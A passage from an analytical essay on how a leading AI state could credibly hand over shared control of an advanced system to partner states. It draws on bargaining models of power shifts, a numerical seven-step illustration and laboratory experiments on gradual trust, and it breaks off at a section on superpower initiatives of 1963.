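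A leader loses less by taking a step it can later reverse. If cancelling the step recovers nine tenths of what the leader gave up, a dishonest leader that appears to sacrifice 10 loses only 1. In the earlier payoffs, being believed raises a sincere leader's payoff from 4 to 6 and a dishonest one's from 4 to 9. A sacrifice that takes the same amount from both cannot distinguish them, because the dishonest leader gains more from being believed and will accept a larger loss. Donating money or accepting a temporary delay would therefore fail, however large the donation or long the delay.

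A useful step has to hurt a dishonest leader much more than a sincere one. Letting partners keep a working copy of the system, or enough compute to run it, does this. A leader that intends to share would have given these up anyway, while one that hopes for sole control loses most of what it wanted. If the transfer also makes reneging worth less to the leader than sharing, the partners no longer need to know which kind of leader they face.

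But the leader then bears the risk, because it cannot recover the copy if its partners cheat. Reversible steps reduce this risk, and in Lockwood and Thomas's model they also help enforce cooperation by making punishment possible. They are still poor evidence of good intentions, since a leader that can close an account next year gives up very little by opening it today.

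## Formal models in which the leader's incentives change

Models of gradual cooperation usually keep each player's payoffs fixed, while theories of war often let them change, because states bargain while one of them is growing stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that states sometimes fight when a peaceful deal would leave both better off, partly because a rising state cannot bind itself to be moderate later.

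This argument holds even when each state knows exactly what the other wants and neither changes its aims. Even if it expects no attack, the declining state fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. Before 1914, Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, to give Germany and Austria-Hungary less reason for an early war. But nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there and Austria could not have resisted. Similarly, the partners in a handover may be sure that the leader will never attack them and still fear the terms it will offer once it no longer needs them.

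### When a shift in power defeats a deal

In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every round. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ in the first round and *p*₂ in every later one, and the winner keeps everything from then on. War costs the declining state *c*, and both states have a discount factor of δ. From the second round onward, the rising state demands as much as it can without provoking a war. The most it can do to keep the peace in the first round is to let the other state have everything for that round. The declining state prefers to fight at once if

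δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

The declining state fights if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise too far relative to the cost of war, because one generous round cannot make up for a permanent loss. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, so that owning everything permanently is worth 10. If war costs the declining state 2 and its rival would win today with a probability of 30%, the declining state fights as soon as it expects that probability to exceed about 36% in the next round.

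Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a more general condition. Two players divide a stream of benefits with a total value of *V*. At any time *t*, each can use some form of power to lock in a payoff, *M*₁(*t*) for the rising player and *M*₂(*t*) for the other, but doing so destroys part of the benefits. Bargaining fails if

δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *V* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

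The left side measures how much the rising player's locked-in payoff grows in one period. The right side is the surplus, meaning what a deal offers beyond what the two players could secure separately. A deal fails if that growth is larger than the surplus.

The earlier two-period example of a leader and its partners meets this condition, if we ignore discounting. The bargain was worth 10 in total, 4 more than the combined value of racing, which would have secured 4 for the leader and 2 for the partners. Once the system works, the leader can get 9 by reneging, which is 5 more than from racing. It can therefore credibly leave its partners no more than 1, less than the 2 they can get by racing. If an earlier transfer had cut the reward for reneging to 5, the leader would have gained only 1 more than from racing, and the deal would have held.

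How large a shift in power a deal can survive also depends on who sets the terms. Fearon lets the rising state make every demand, so it takes all the benefit of avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers. Take an example where the discount factor is 0.9, the rising state starts with a 30% chance of winning a war, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. The declining state fights only if that chance will rise above 61% in Powell's version, compared with 36% in Fearon's. This is a reason to agree in advance on who may propose changes to the deal once the leader's system works, though such a rule helps only while the leader obeys it.

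For very patient states, Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the probability of victory and *d* is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys at least half of the benefits, no rise in the probability of victory is large enough to make war worthwhile. That suggests a nuclear power would not start a war over a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives other reasons to doubt that it would, including that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

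Powell's condition applies to any wasteful way of locking in a share, including coups and civil wars. Partners could protect their share by keeping their chip-making machines at home or starting their own AI project. These choices waste much less than a war, so a much smaller expected shift could lead partners to make them.

### A handover shifts power too

Each step of a handover moves some power from the leader to the partners, which can cause the same problem in reverse. The leader may be willing to share some power but fear that its partners will use their new strength to demand more. Fearon cites Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him not to demand more afterwards, and their refusal led to the Winter War.

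Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that divide territory in each round. The territory each state holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. If small transfers of territory cause only small changes in these odds, the weaker state never fights to avoid conceding. It yields in a series of small steps, each of which leaves it just willing to accept the next demand.

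The outcome depends on how much an extra piece of territory improves a state's chances. If the effect is small, the two states settle on a stable, fairly equal division. If it is large, the state that starts with more gradually takes almost everything. A leader would therefore need to know whether a slightly larger share of compute gives a slight advantage or a decisive one. In the second case, small concessions could take the handover well past the point where the leader meant to stop.

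War becomes possible in this model if the odds jump, as they might when a state gains a mountain pass. Very patient states would fight over even a small jump. Powell traces that result to an assumption under which patient states lose almost nothing by fighting. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the benefits, war requires a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points when *d* is one fifth. Giving a partner a usable copy of the weights may cause a jump of this kind.

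How partners pay for a handover also matters. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) models a state that pays a stronger one not to attack. After a single lump sum, the stronger state has no reason to keep its promise. Continuing payments give it something to lose, and can keep the peace even if they make it stronger. But this result assumes that both sides are indifferent to risk. If the weaker state strongly fears being destroyed, there may be no safe series of payments, because each one brings that outcome closer.

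### How the leader's incentives could change midway

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this theory to a related promise, in which the United States would pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of its adversaries. They distinguish a "power shift", in which a state becomes stronger, from a "type shift", in which its aims change. A handover is also vulnerable to a change in the leader's surroundings. There are thus three ways in which its incentives could change before the last step:

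- The leader's capability grows. It needs its partners less and would gain more from sole control. Penalties also lose their force, because a sum that looks enormous today may look trivial after rapid economic growth.
- The leader's government changes. New officials may not want what their predecessors wanted, and Patell and Guest add that the same officials may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Changes of policy have ended arms treaties before.
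- The rivalry that made sharing attractive fades. A competing project may stall, or the leader may find another supplier of chip-making machines. Reneging then brings no more than before, but completing the handover is worth less.

### An illustration with seven steps

The following numbers are invented. Completing a handover is worth 100 to the leader. Reneging is worth 20 at the start, and this gain doubles every six months as the leader's project improves. The handover needs seven steps of four months each, and the leader can stop at any time before the last one is complete.

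If the steps do not reduce the gain from reneging, the gain passes 100 after about 14 months, when only three steps of the 28-month process are done. The result changes if each completed step also cuts the gain by a quarter, perhaps because partners now hold some of the compute or have learned some of the methods.

| Just before the end of step | Month | Gain from reneging if steps do not reduce it | Gain if each completed step cuts it by a quarter |
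|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 38 |
| 3 | 12 | 80 | 45 |
| 4 | 16 | 127 | 54 |
| 5 | 20 | 202 | 64 |
| 6 | 24 | 320 | 76 |
| 7 | 28 | 508 | 90 |
| 8 (if needed) | 32 | 806 | 108 |

With these cuts, the gain is only about 90 just before the seventh step ends, so the leader completes the handover. If the plan needed an eighth step, the gain would reach about 108 and the leader would stop.

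The leader keeps to the handover by only a thin margin. If each step cut the gain by a fifth instead of a quarter, the leader would renege shortly before the end of the sixth step. If the gain doubled every five months instead of six, cuts of a quarter would fail shortly before the end of the fifth step. If a fading rivalry lowered the value of completing the handover from 100 to 60, the leader would stop after four steps. Each step would have to cut the gain by about 37% to offset its growth indefinitely.

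Taking the steps faster partly substitutes for reducing the gain from reneging. Seven steps of slightly less than two months each would finish before reneging became worthwhile, even if they did not reduce the gain at all. But inspectors would have to check each step within that time.

A change of government can end the handover regardless of the payoffs. If each four-month step carried a 5% chance that a new government would take office and cancel the plan, the chance of completing all seven steps would be about 70%.

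A fixed penalty deters reneging much less than a proportional cut does. Patell and Guest discuss an escrow that the leader would forfeit if it broke its promise and recover if it kept it. In the illustration, a deposit worth 30 would delay the point at which the leader gains by reneging from about 14 months to about 16. To deter reneging for all 28 months, the deposit would have to be worth 408, four times the value of the handover. Patell and Guest still consider escrow one of the more promising kinds of costly signal, because it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments punishing a broken promise.

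### Why building trust is not enough

Trust-building steps can correct a mistaken belief about the leader, but in the illustration, partners who expect it to renege are right. The more they learn about its incentives, the less willing they should be to continue. Powell finds a similar pattern in the 1930s, when better information made war more likely because it revealed a real conflict. Early in 1938 a senior British official could still believe that Hitler's ambitions might end with Austria and the Sudetenland. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to accommodate him.

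The leader's record could also mislead its partners, as in Wheeler's objection to GRIT. In the version without cuts, reneging already beats completion after 14 months, but the leader would gain more by waiting. If it carried out six steps and broke off just before the end of the seventh, it would gain 508.

The steps thus have to reduce the gain from reneging as well as show good intentions. Fearon pointed out in 1995 that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because its rival then has less reason to attack. He saw the old European practice of "compensation" as an example. Under it, a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too.

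In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) models states that negotiate over the sources of their power as well as over disputed territory. He proves that if both sides know everything relevant, they always find a peaceful agreement, however large or fast the expected shift in power. One of his historical cases is the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over weapons that would have strengthened the Soviet position as soon as they became operational.

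However, such a concession may achieve little by itself. In another of Chadefaux's examples, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, and the two countries were at war within days. Chadefaux also finds that bargaining over power can fail if there are more than two players, if the players value the future differently, or if the necessary concessions would be too damaging in domestic politics. All three conditions are likely in a handover. In his basic model, sources of power also have no other use, whereas an advanced AI system would bring both wealth and power, so the leader would have to give up some of each.

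### Why partners may never begin

As in the two-period example, partners who foresee that the leader will stop may refuse to start. Suppose each of the seven steps reduces the partners' payoff by 5 and immediately adds 2, and a completed handover adds another 60. They would gain 39 overall if the handover finished. But if they expect it to stop after three steps, they would lose 15 and gain only 6, so they stay out.

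Uncertainty about completion can make starting worthwhile. With these figures, partners would begin if they thought the chance of completion was above about 19% and the only other possible outcome was a halt after three steps. Patell and Guest similarly argue that an adversary is very hard to reassure if it is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power and want to use it. If it doubts either, much weaker measures may be enough.

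Partners should also be willing to take a step if its immediate benefit to them at least matches what they give up. If each step brought them 6 instead of 2, they would be 3 ahead even if the handover stopped after three steps. Safety test results that help a partner protect its own networks could provide such a benefit, as could cheap access to a model that its hospitals can use. The leader also needs an immediate benefit, such as reports of faults its engineers missed.

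But a step does not pay for itself if it destroys the partner's alternative to cooperating. A country that closed its laboratories in exchange for access, as under Forethought's plan, might save money every year and still be much worse off if the process halted, because its engineers would have gone elsewhere. The calculation should therefore include the cost of rebuilding the country's own project.

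Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* describes another consequence of foresight. States that expect no agreement to be enforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, and may refuse every offer or accept one they do not intend to honour. Serious negotiations therefore tend to take place where enforcement already looks possible. Historical phased agreements may make gradualism look more effective than it is, because the least promising cases never reached the first step.

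### Time lost to bargaining over terms

Fearon's 1998 model also gives a formula for the time that states lose by holding out for better terms. There are two possible deals, each state prefers a different one, and both wait for the other to give in. While they wait, they discount future benefits at a rate *r* and bear the costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ of having no agreement. If neither concedes at once, the average wait is

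(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *x* and *y* are the first state's shares under the two deals. Suppose the leader would receive 60% of the benefits under one deal and 40% under the other. The benefits are worth 1 a year, each side loses 0.5 a year without a deal, and *r* is 10% a year. The average wait is then about 13 months. If the leader's gain from reneging followed the path in the illustration throughout that time, the bargaining would use up almost all of the 14 months before reneging paid.

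If both sides valued the future more, so that *r* fell to 5%, the average wait would double. Patience also makes a deal easier to enforce, but quick detection of cheating does so without lengthening the bargaining.

Fearon finds that states agree sooner if they expect the gains from cooperation to disappear at a fixed date, because they would have less time to benefit from better terms. Partners that saw the leader's incentives changing would have good reason to settle quickly, but the leader might not. As its project improves, the leader loses less from having no agreement, and in Fearon's model a state in that position becomes less willing to honour a deal that favours the other side. In time, only terms that favour the leader may be enforceable. This suggests that partners should accept a somewhat smaller share to start earlier.

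### Large steps first or last

The order of the transfers affects the outcome even when their total effect is the same. Each of the following schedules uses the timing of the seven-step illustration and would cut the gain from reneging by about 87% if completed.

| Schedule of cuts | Gain before end of step 2 | Before end of step 6 | Before end of step 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cuts of a quarter | 38 | 76 | 90 | Leader completes the handover |
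| One cut of a half, then six of about a fifth | 25 | 66 | 84 | Leader completes the handover |
| Six cuts of about a fifth, then one of a half | 40 | 106 | not reached | Leader stops after five steps |

An early cut reduces the temptation at every later decision, while the final step's cut comes too late to affect any. Putting the largest cut first also gives some protection against surprises. If the gain doubled every five months, the leader would stop after four steps if they were equal, and after five if the largest came first.

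Starting with a large transfer conflicts with the advice to start small, which comes from models with constant incentives, such as Watson's. The leader may also refuse to make a large first transfer if it would sharply increase the partners' power. Equal steps are a compromise, and may be the best one when each side has similar doubts about the other. Leaving the largest transfer until last protects the leader for longest, but is the worst choice if the leader's incentives are changing quickly.

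Partners should delay the payments they make in return. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies a relationship in which one party must honour the current agreement and the other can renege, such as an employer paying a worker who may take the money and do nothing. Every efficient agreement that the worker would keep eventually reaches a phase in which the worker receives the best terms available, and the prospect of those terms encourages good behaviour until then. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) find a similar pattern in trade between a buyer and a seller whose costs the buyer does not know. Late payments and gradually rising volumes deter the seller from a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy.

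In a handover, the leader is the party most likely to break off, so partners could hold back money or machines until the final step. Moving payments worth 30 to the end would raise the value of completing the handover at that point from 100 to 130. With quarter cuts, the leader would then carry out up to nine steps, but without any cuts it would hold out for only about two extra months.

Delaying the leader's compensation has limits. The leader may not be able to build the system unless it gets the machines early. It also has to trust its partners to compensate it once they have what they wanted. Ray's model avoids this problem by binding one side to the current agreement, but nothing comparable binds a sovereign state.

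The most useful early transfers would therefore sharply reduce the leader's gain from sole control while giving a dishonest partner little to misuse. A kill switch that the leader could not disable might qualify, though a partner could use it to threaten the project even while the leader was keeping its word.

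## Laboratory experiments on conciliatory steps and rising stakes

The formal models assume that players calculate correctly and expect others to do the same. Researchers can check this by paying people to play similar games in a laboratory. Psychologists began doing so in the 1960s to test Osgood's ideas about conciliation, and economists and political scientists have since studied rising stakes and reassurance. Small steps helped in some of these games, made no difference in others, and reduced the players' gains in still others.

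### Conciliation by a programmed opponent

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold carried out much of the laboratory work on GRIT. His subjects played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent that followed a script, so he could change one feature of the opponent's behaviour and keep the rest the same.

*Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) tested how an opponent's retaliation affects the response to its later conciliation. In the experiment, sixty women threatened an opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When a subject imposed the penalty, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her in return. After this first exchange, the opponent began sending promises to cooperate and kept them all.

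Subjects who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more in the first block of these later rounds than those who had lost 5 or 20 points. But an opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally, which weakens the case for proportionate retaliation.

The advantage of equal retaliation also faded. Lindskold and colleagues suspected that it faded because the opponent never punished subjects who exploited its promises. If so, the result supports the emphasis on self-defence in Osgood's later rules, because conciliation seems to lose its effect once the other side learns that it can take advantage without being punished.

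In further experiments up to 1986, Lindskold and colleagues generally found that participants cooperated more with an opponent that announced its cooperative moves and then made them than with one that silently played tit-for-tat. The wording of the announcement had only a weak effect. This suggests that whether a leader does what it announced matters more than how it words the announcement.

The scripted opponent kept its promises because the experimenters had programmed it to, and it could not be tempted to break them. These experiments therefore show how people respond to a reliable initiator, but not whether an initiator will stay reliable, which is what partners in a handover would worry about most.

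A leader is also stronger than its partners, which may make conciliation less likely on both sides. Lawler (1992) proposed that bargainers use more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones when their power is unequal than when it is equal. He found support in research on how much each side depends on the other and how much each can punish the other. If this applies to states, the early steps of a handover would be the hardest, and later ones would get easier as power evened out. But if the leader's project improved faster than the leader shared control, power would become more unequal and later steps would get harder.

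### Rising stakes when nobody gains by cheating

In July 2010, economists tested the effect of gradually raising the stakes at Renmin University of China in Beijing. They divided 256 people, mostly students, into 64 groups of four. In each period, every member received 20 points and chose whether to put a fixed number of them, the stake, into a joint project. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stake.

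Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who expected the others to contribute had no reason to hold back, but it was hard to be sure that they would. A contributor gained the stake if all three others contributed and lost it otherwise, so contributing was worthwhile only if the chance of success was at least one half. If the other three decided independently, each had to be at least about 79% likely to contribute.

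The economists compared three schedules. All groups faced the same high stake, 14 points in most sessions, from period 7 to period 12.

| Stake in periods 1 to 6 | Groups that succeeded in period 7 | Groups that succeeded in period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 17% | 17% |
| 2 throughout, followed by a jump to 14 | 33% | 33% |
| 2, rising by 2 each period to 12 | 67% | 61% |

Starting small mattered because a project failed if any one of the group's four members did not contribute. About 60% of players contributed in the first period when the stake was high, compared with over 90% when it was low. If members decide independently, these rates give a group a 13% chance of success at the high stake and a 66% chance at the low stake, which is close to what happened. After a failure, fewer than one in five groups succeeded in the next period.

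When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of players contributing fell by only about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40 points. Over the last six periods, the groups that faced this jump did not do significantly better than those that had faced the high stake from the beginning. Groups whose stake rose gradually did better than those that faced the jump over the same periods, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

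This result suggests that a handover could fail if it needs every partner to cooperate at every step. If ten partners each had a 90% chance of carrying out their part, there would be only a 35% chance that all of them did. Starting with a few partners may help. In 2006 the economist Roberto Weber found that groups that began small and slowly added members coordinated better than groups that were large from the start.

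The players in Beijing did not know the later stakes in advance, so the jump surprised them. A leader that published its timetable could prepare its partners for a large step, which might reduce the harm from a sudden increase. But a handover also involves a temptation to cheat, which was absent from this game. The results are relevant to partners who all want the handover to succeed but doubt that the others will follow through. They are not evidence that small steps would restrain a leader that gains by reneging.

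A second stage of the experiment tested whether confidence carried over to new partners. The economists reshuffled the players into new groups and kept the stake high. In the first period, 86% of those who had experienced gradual stakes contributed, compared with 74% of the others. The difference disappeared by the next period, after players had seen how their new groups behaved. Similarly, if a leader builds trust with a partner government, that government's successor might get only a brief benefit of the doubt.

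### Rising stakes when one side can cheat

In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) studied gradually rising stakes in a game where one player can gain by cheating. They recruited 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz and assigned each the role of "sender" or "receiver". The sender, like the partners in a handover, chooses how far to trust the other player. The receiver, like the leader, can then repay that trust or "default" and keep most of the gain.

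In the gradual version, the sender could choose no trust or one of three levels of trust. These were the payoffs in the basic game, in points:

| Level of trust | Sender and receiver if the receiver repays it | Sender and receiver if the receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 and 15 | no choice to make |
| Low | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 |
| Medium | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 |
| High | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 |

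Other subjects played an all-or-nothing version, in which the sender could choose only no trust or high trust. After each round, the match had a three-in-four chance of continuing, so the average match lasted four rounds. One in eight receivers was a computer that always repaid trust, and the senders knew this.

Gradual stakes limit what a sender can lose, but they delay the larger gains. Whether the protection is worth the delay depends on how many receivers are honest. In the basic game, a sender who never trusts can expect 96 points over a match. High trust brings 224 if the receiver always repays it. If the receiver defaults at once, the sender gets nothing in the first round and can expect 72 points from the remaining rounds by refusing to trust again. Immediate high trust is therefore worth the risk if the chance of meeting an honest receiver is above 24/152, or about 16%. The computer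 alone provided a 12.5% chance, so the total would reach that threshold if about 4% of the human receivers were honest too.

Kartal and colleagues then made trust less attractive in three other pairs of games. They increased the sender's loss from betrayal in one pair and reduced the sender's gain from cooperation in another. In the last pair they kept the reduced gain and added three computers that always defaulted. The results below are from matches played after subjects had gained experience. Joint gains are a percentage of what full cooperation would have added to the earnings from a match without trust.

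| Game | Honest human receivers needed for immediate trust to pay | Joint gains with gradual trust | Joint gains with all-or-nothing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4% | 33% | 46% |
| Larger loss from betrayal | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gain from cooperation | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gain and three dishonest computers | 42% | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. Gradual trust reduced joint gains when immediate trust was a good bet and increased them when it was a poor one, roughly as the theory predicts. When immediate trust was a poor bet, most senders in the all-or-nothing game refused to trust, while those who could start small usually did.

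A handover between rivals probably resembles the last row more than the first, and this favours small steps. But even there, gradual trust achieved only 13% of the possible joint gain. Receivers got nearly all of it, and senders did about as well as if they had never trusted anyone. Senders in the all-or-nothing version lost more. For partners with good reason to doubt the leader, small steps may therefore do more to limit losses than to secure a share of the gains.

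The receivers' behaviour also gives some support to Wheeler's objection that good conduct at low stakes may not last. In the first round of the basic game, human receivers repaid low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. Many said afterwards that they had imitated the honest computer at low levels of trust, hoping the sender would trust them more later. Starting small was still the senders' best strategy in the gradual game. It reduced what they lost to dishonest receivers who defaulted early, although it did not reveal every dishonest receiver in time.

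Receivers also tended to repay high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the gradual one. Kartal and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Receivers who are tested often may infer that others expect them to default, which weakens their wish to act honourably, or they may think harder about which choice earns them more. A long series of checks could conceivably have the same effect on the officials in charge of an AI project, though governments may be less motivated by honour in the first place.

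Gradualism was a disadvantage in these games partly because they were short. They lasted four rounds on average, so a sender that used two of them for tests had little time left to benefit from high trust. A handover would have the same problem if the leader's incentives were likely to change after a few steps.

Other experiments on cheating also give mixed results. In *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, players who had to decide how much to entrust to someone whose motives they didn't know earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal throughout. The economists James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson divided a fixed total stake between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In 2006 they reported that players did best when the first round was smaller than the second, but that cooperation was low when the stakes were high. The illustration with seven steps put the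 largest transfer first because the temptation to cheat grew by itself, and neither experiment included a temptation of that kind.

Gradual change may also be a poor way to revive a process that has already failed. The economists Offerman and van der Veen studied groups whose members had stopped contributing to a shared benefit, and subsidised their contributions. A large subsidy did more to restore cooperation when introduced all at once than in stages.

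### Contributions that players could not take back

Few experiments have compared reversible with irreversible steps. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) does so on a small scale. It starts from Thomas Schelling's example of two people who are each willing to give a large sum to the Red Cross, but only if the other does too. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than the latest instalment.

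In their first experiment, fifty students at the University of Arizona played in groups of five. Each player received 50 tokens a round and had 90 seconds to move some of them into a group account. Each token in that account paid a third of a token to every member, including the contributor. A player who contributed one token lost two thirds of a token if nobody else contributed, and gained two thirds if the other four each contributed one too. Everyone could see all five current contributions throughout the round.

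Half of the groups could raise or lower their contributions until time ran out, while the others could only raise them. Over ten rounds, contributions declined in the groups that could lower them and stayed fairly steady in the others. But the average over all rounds did not differ significantly between the two types, and there were only five groups of each.

Players who could withdraw tokens sometimes put in many early in a round to encourage others, then removed them in the last few seconds. The others had no time to respond, so a large visible contribution was barely a commitment. A leader that could cancel its partners' access just before the last step would also leave them no time to respond.

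A second experiment, with a hundred students, varied what players knew about one another's contributions. Some groups saw only the highest current contribution and others saw only the lowest. Contributions increased over the ten rounds in only one of the four conditions, where players saw the lowest contribution and could not withdraw their own. In the groups that succeeded, players typically stayed about one token above the lowest figure, so that figure slowly rose.

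Results varied widely even in this condition. Three of the five groups contributed between 60% and 100% of their tokens in the later rounds, and two fell below 10%. In one of those two groups, a player gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds and explained that this was the dominant strategy, the choice that pays best whatever the others do. The other players could see that the lowest contribution stayed at zero, and they stopped contributing too.

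Kurzban and colleagues argue that people are willing to contribute if others do about the same, but hate to contribute much more than the rest. They cite an experiment by the psychologists Chen and Komorita, in which players made pledges before contributing. Players contributed as much as 73% of what they had when a pledge bound everyone in the group to the same amount, but 36% when it bound only the player who made it. Osgood's announced unilateral step resembles the second kind of pledge. An agreement under which each party's step takes effect only when the others match it would be closer to the first, although states would still need a way to enforce it.

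Commitments did not always have to be irreversible to increase contributions. *Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real‐time protocol of play* (Goren, 2004) studied a shared benefit that the group either obtained in full or not at all. Players who could withdraw their contributions at any time during a round contributed considerably more than players who all had to decide at once, probably because anyone who withdrew from a group with just enough contributors would have lost the benefit too. A handover might be designed the same way if the leader needed every partner's contribution until the end, but a leader that could do without them would not have this reason to stay.

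Faster reactions may also help less in groups than in pairs. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, some groups of four could change their contributions continuously for ten minutes, while others could change them only at ten fixed moments. Continuous time had a weaker effect than in simpler games, apparently because the players had trouble coordinating. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, shorter rounds remove much of the inefficiency, but the model has only two players, who have no trouble coordinating.

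In the Arizona experiment, contributions were irreversible for at most 90 seconds, and players received new tokens each round. This design tested whether small binding steps encourage others to follow, but it could not test whether people would agree to a final step with permanent consequences.

### Reassurance between players with compatible aims

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random for each game, and each player had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being benign.

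In the second round, a benign player earned a dollar if both players cooperated, 67 cents for defecting while the other cooperated, 33 cents if both defected, and nothing for cooperating while the other defected. A hostile player's payoffs were the same, except that mutual cooperation earned 67 cents and defecting while the other cooperated earned a dollar. The first-round payoffs were these amounts multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2.

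The researchers chose conditions that favoured cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust, the model predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round, but in practice they cooperated much less often. Pooled across all levels of initial trust, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. The highest rate in any single combination was 54%, when two thirds of players were benign and the two rounds were worth the same. When only a third were benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes.

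Costly signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest first-round stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated were benign, so cooperation revealed little. At the highest stakes the figure was nearly 85%, but far fewer benign players cooperated. Intermediate stakes gave the best results because cooperation was both fairly common and fairly informative.

Much of the shortfall seems to have come from excessive pessimism. In conditions where a benign player could expect to earn more by cooperating in the first round, 43% of choices were still defections. In one such condition, cooperation was worth an average of 91 cents over the game and defection 65 cents. Benign players who defected in these conditions guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated, and a friendly move by the other player raised their trust less.

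Some partners might similarly dismiss a sincere step by an AI leader. The leader could respond with a larger step, but the experiment suggests that larger risks also deter well-intentioned players. In preliminary trials with low initial trust, reassurance worked best at smaller first-round stakes than the model had predicted. Distrustful governments may therefore need to start with smaller steps than theory would suggest and accept that each one will be weaker evidence of good intentions.

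Kydd's game has only one round for building trust, whereas GRIT relies on repeated initiatives. Players met a new partner in each game, so the experiment cannot show whether four or five friendly moves by the same partner would have convinced the pessimists. People did not play differently as they gained experience, which suggests that practice alone would not have removed their doubts.

### From students to governments

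The amounts at stake in these games were small. The Beijing players earned about three dollars on average, enough to buy a student's meals for a day or two, and those in Vienna and Konstanz earned about €33. People may take more care when their country's security is at risk, or may become more fearful. Yoder and Haynes think that experienced policymakers might act more rationally than students, in which case benign governments would reassure each other more often than the students did. They also note that some real governments appear to assume the worst about rivals, as many of the students did.

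States are also groups, and people may respond to trust differently in a group than on their own. In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) combined 212 results on the relation between trust and cooperation in games of this kind. People who trusted others cooperated more, but the relation was weaker in games between groups than between individuals. In most of the experiments on gradual stakes, individuals made their own decisions, so the results may overstate how much a government would respond to growing trust.

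The same analysis found that trust is more closely related to cooperation when the players' interests conflict more. It measured conflict in the prisoner's dilemma by

(*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *S*)

where the letters stand for the usual payoffs and a lower value means more conflict. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the value is 0.4. Doubling all four payoffs leaves it unchanged, so raising the stakes in proportion does not by itself increase the conflict. But if only the temptation to defect rises, from 5 to 9, the value falls to 0.22. A leader whose gain from sole control keeps growing is in this second situation. Partners' cooperation would then depend more on their trust in the leader, just as the leader's incentives made that trust less justified.

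None of the experiments in Beijing, Vienna and Konstanz, Arizona or Purdue let one player's alternative to cooperation improve as the game went on. In Kartal and colleagues' trust game, the receiver could gain more by defaulting only if the sender chose to trust more, so a cautious sender could keep the temptation small. The receivers' payoffs shrank by a third each round, because the researchers wanted receivers to value the future less than senders did. By contrast, an AI leader's gain from reneging could grow even if its partners did nothing.

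A closer test could modify the same trust game so that the receiver's payoff from defaulting rises every round, whatever the sender does, and the receiver can permanently give up part of it in the early rounds. Researchers could then see whether receivers give up enough before the temptation becomes too large, and whether senders wait for them to do so before offering high trust.

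## Unilateral initiatives between the superpowers, 1963 to 1992

American and Soviet leaders tried conciliatory steps with their countries' security at stake, whereas players in laboratory games risk a few dollars. The leaders came closest to Osgood's plan in 1963, in the late 1980s and in the autumn of 1991.

The superpowers often attached conditions to their initiatives. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) reviewed Soviet and American initiatives from 1953 to 1997 and found that most of the successful ones relied on "conditional reciprocity", in which the initiator specifies what the other side must do in return and acts only if it does. Under GRIT, the initiator only invites a reply. A condition protects a leader from critics at home, but Bunn and Holloway think it may do less to change the other side's view of the initiator as an enemy.

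### The exchange of 1963

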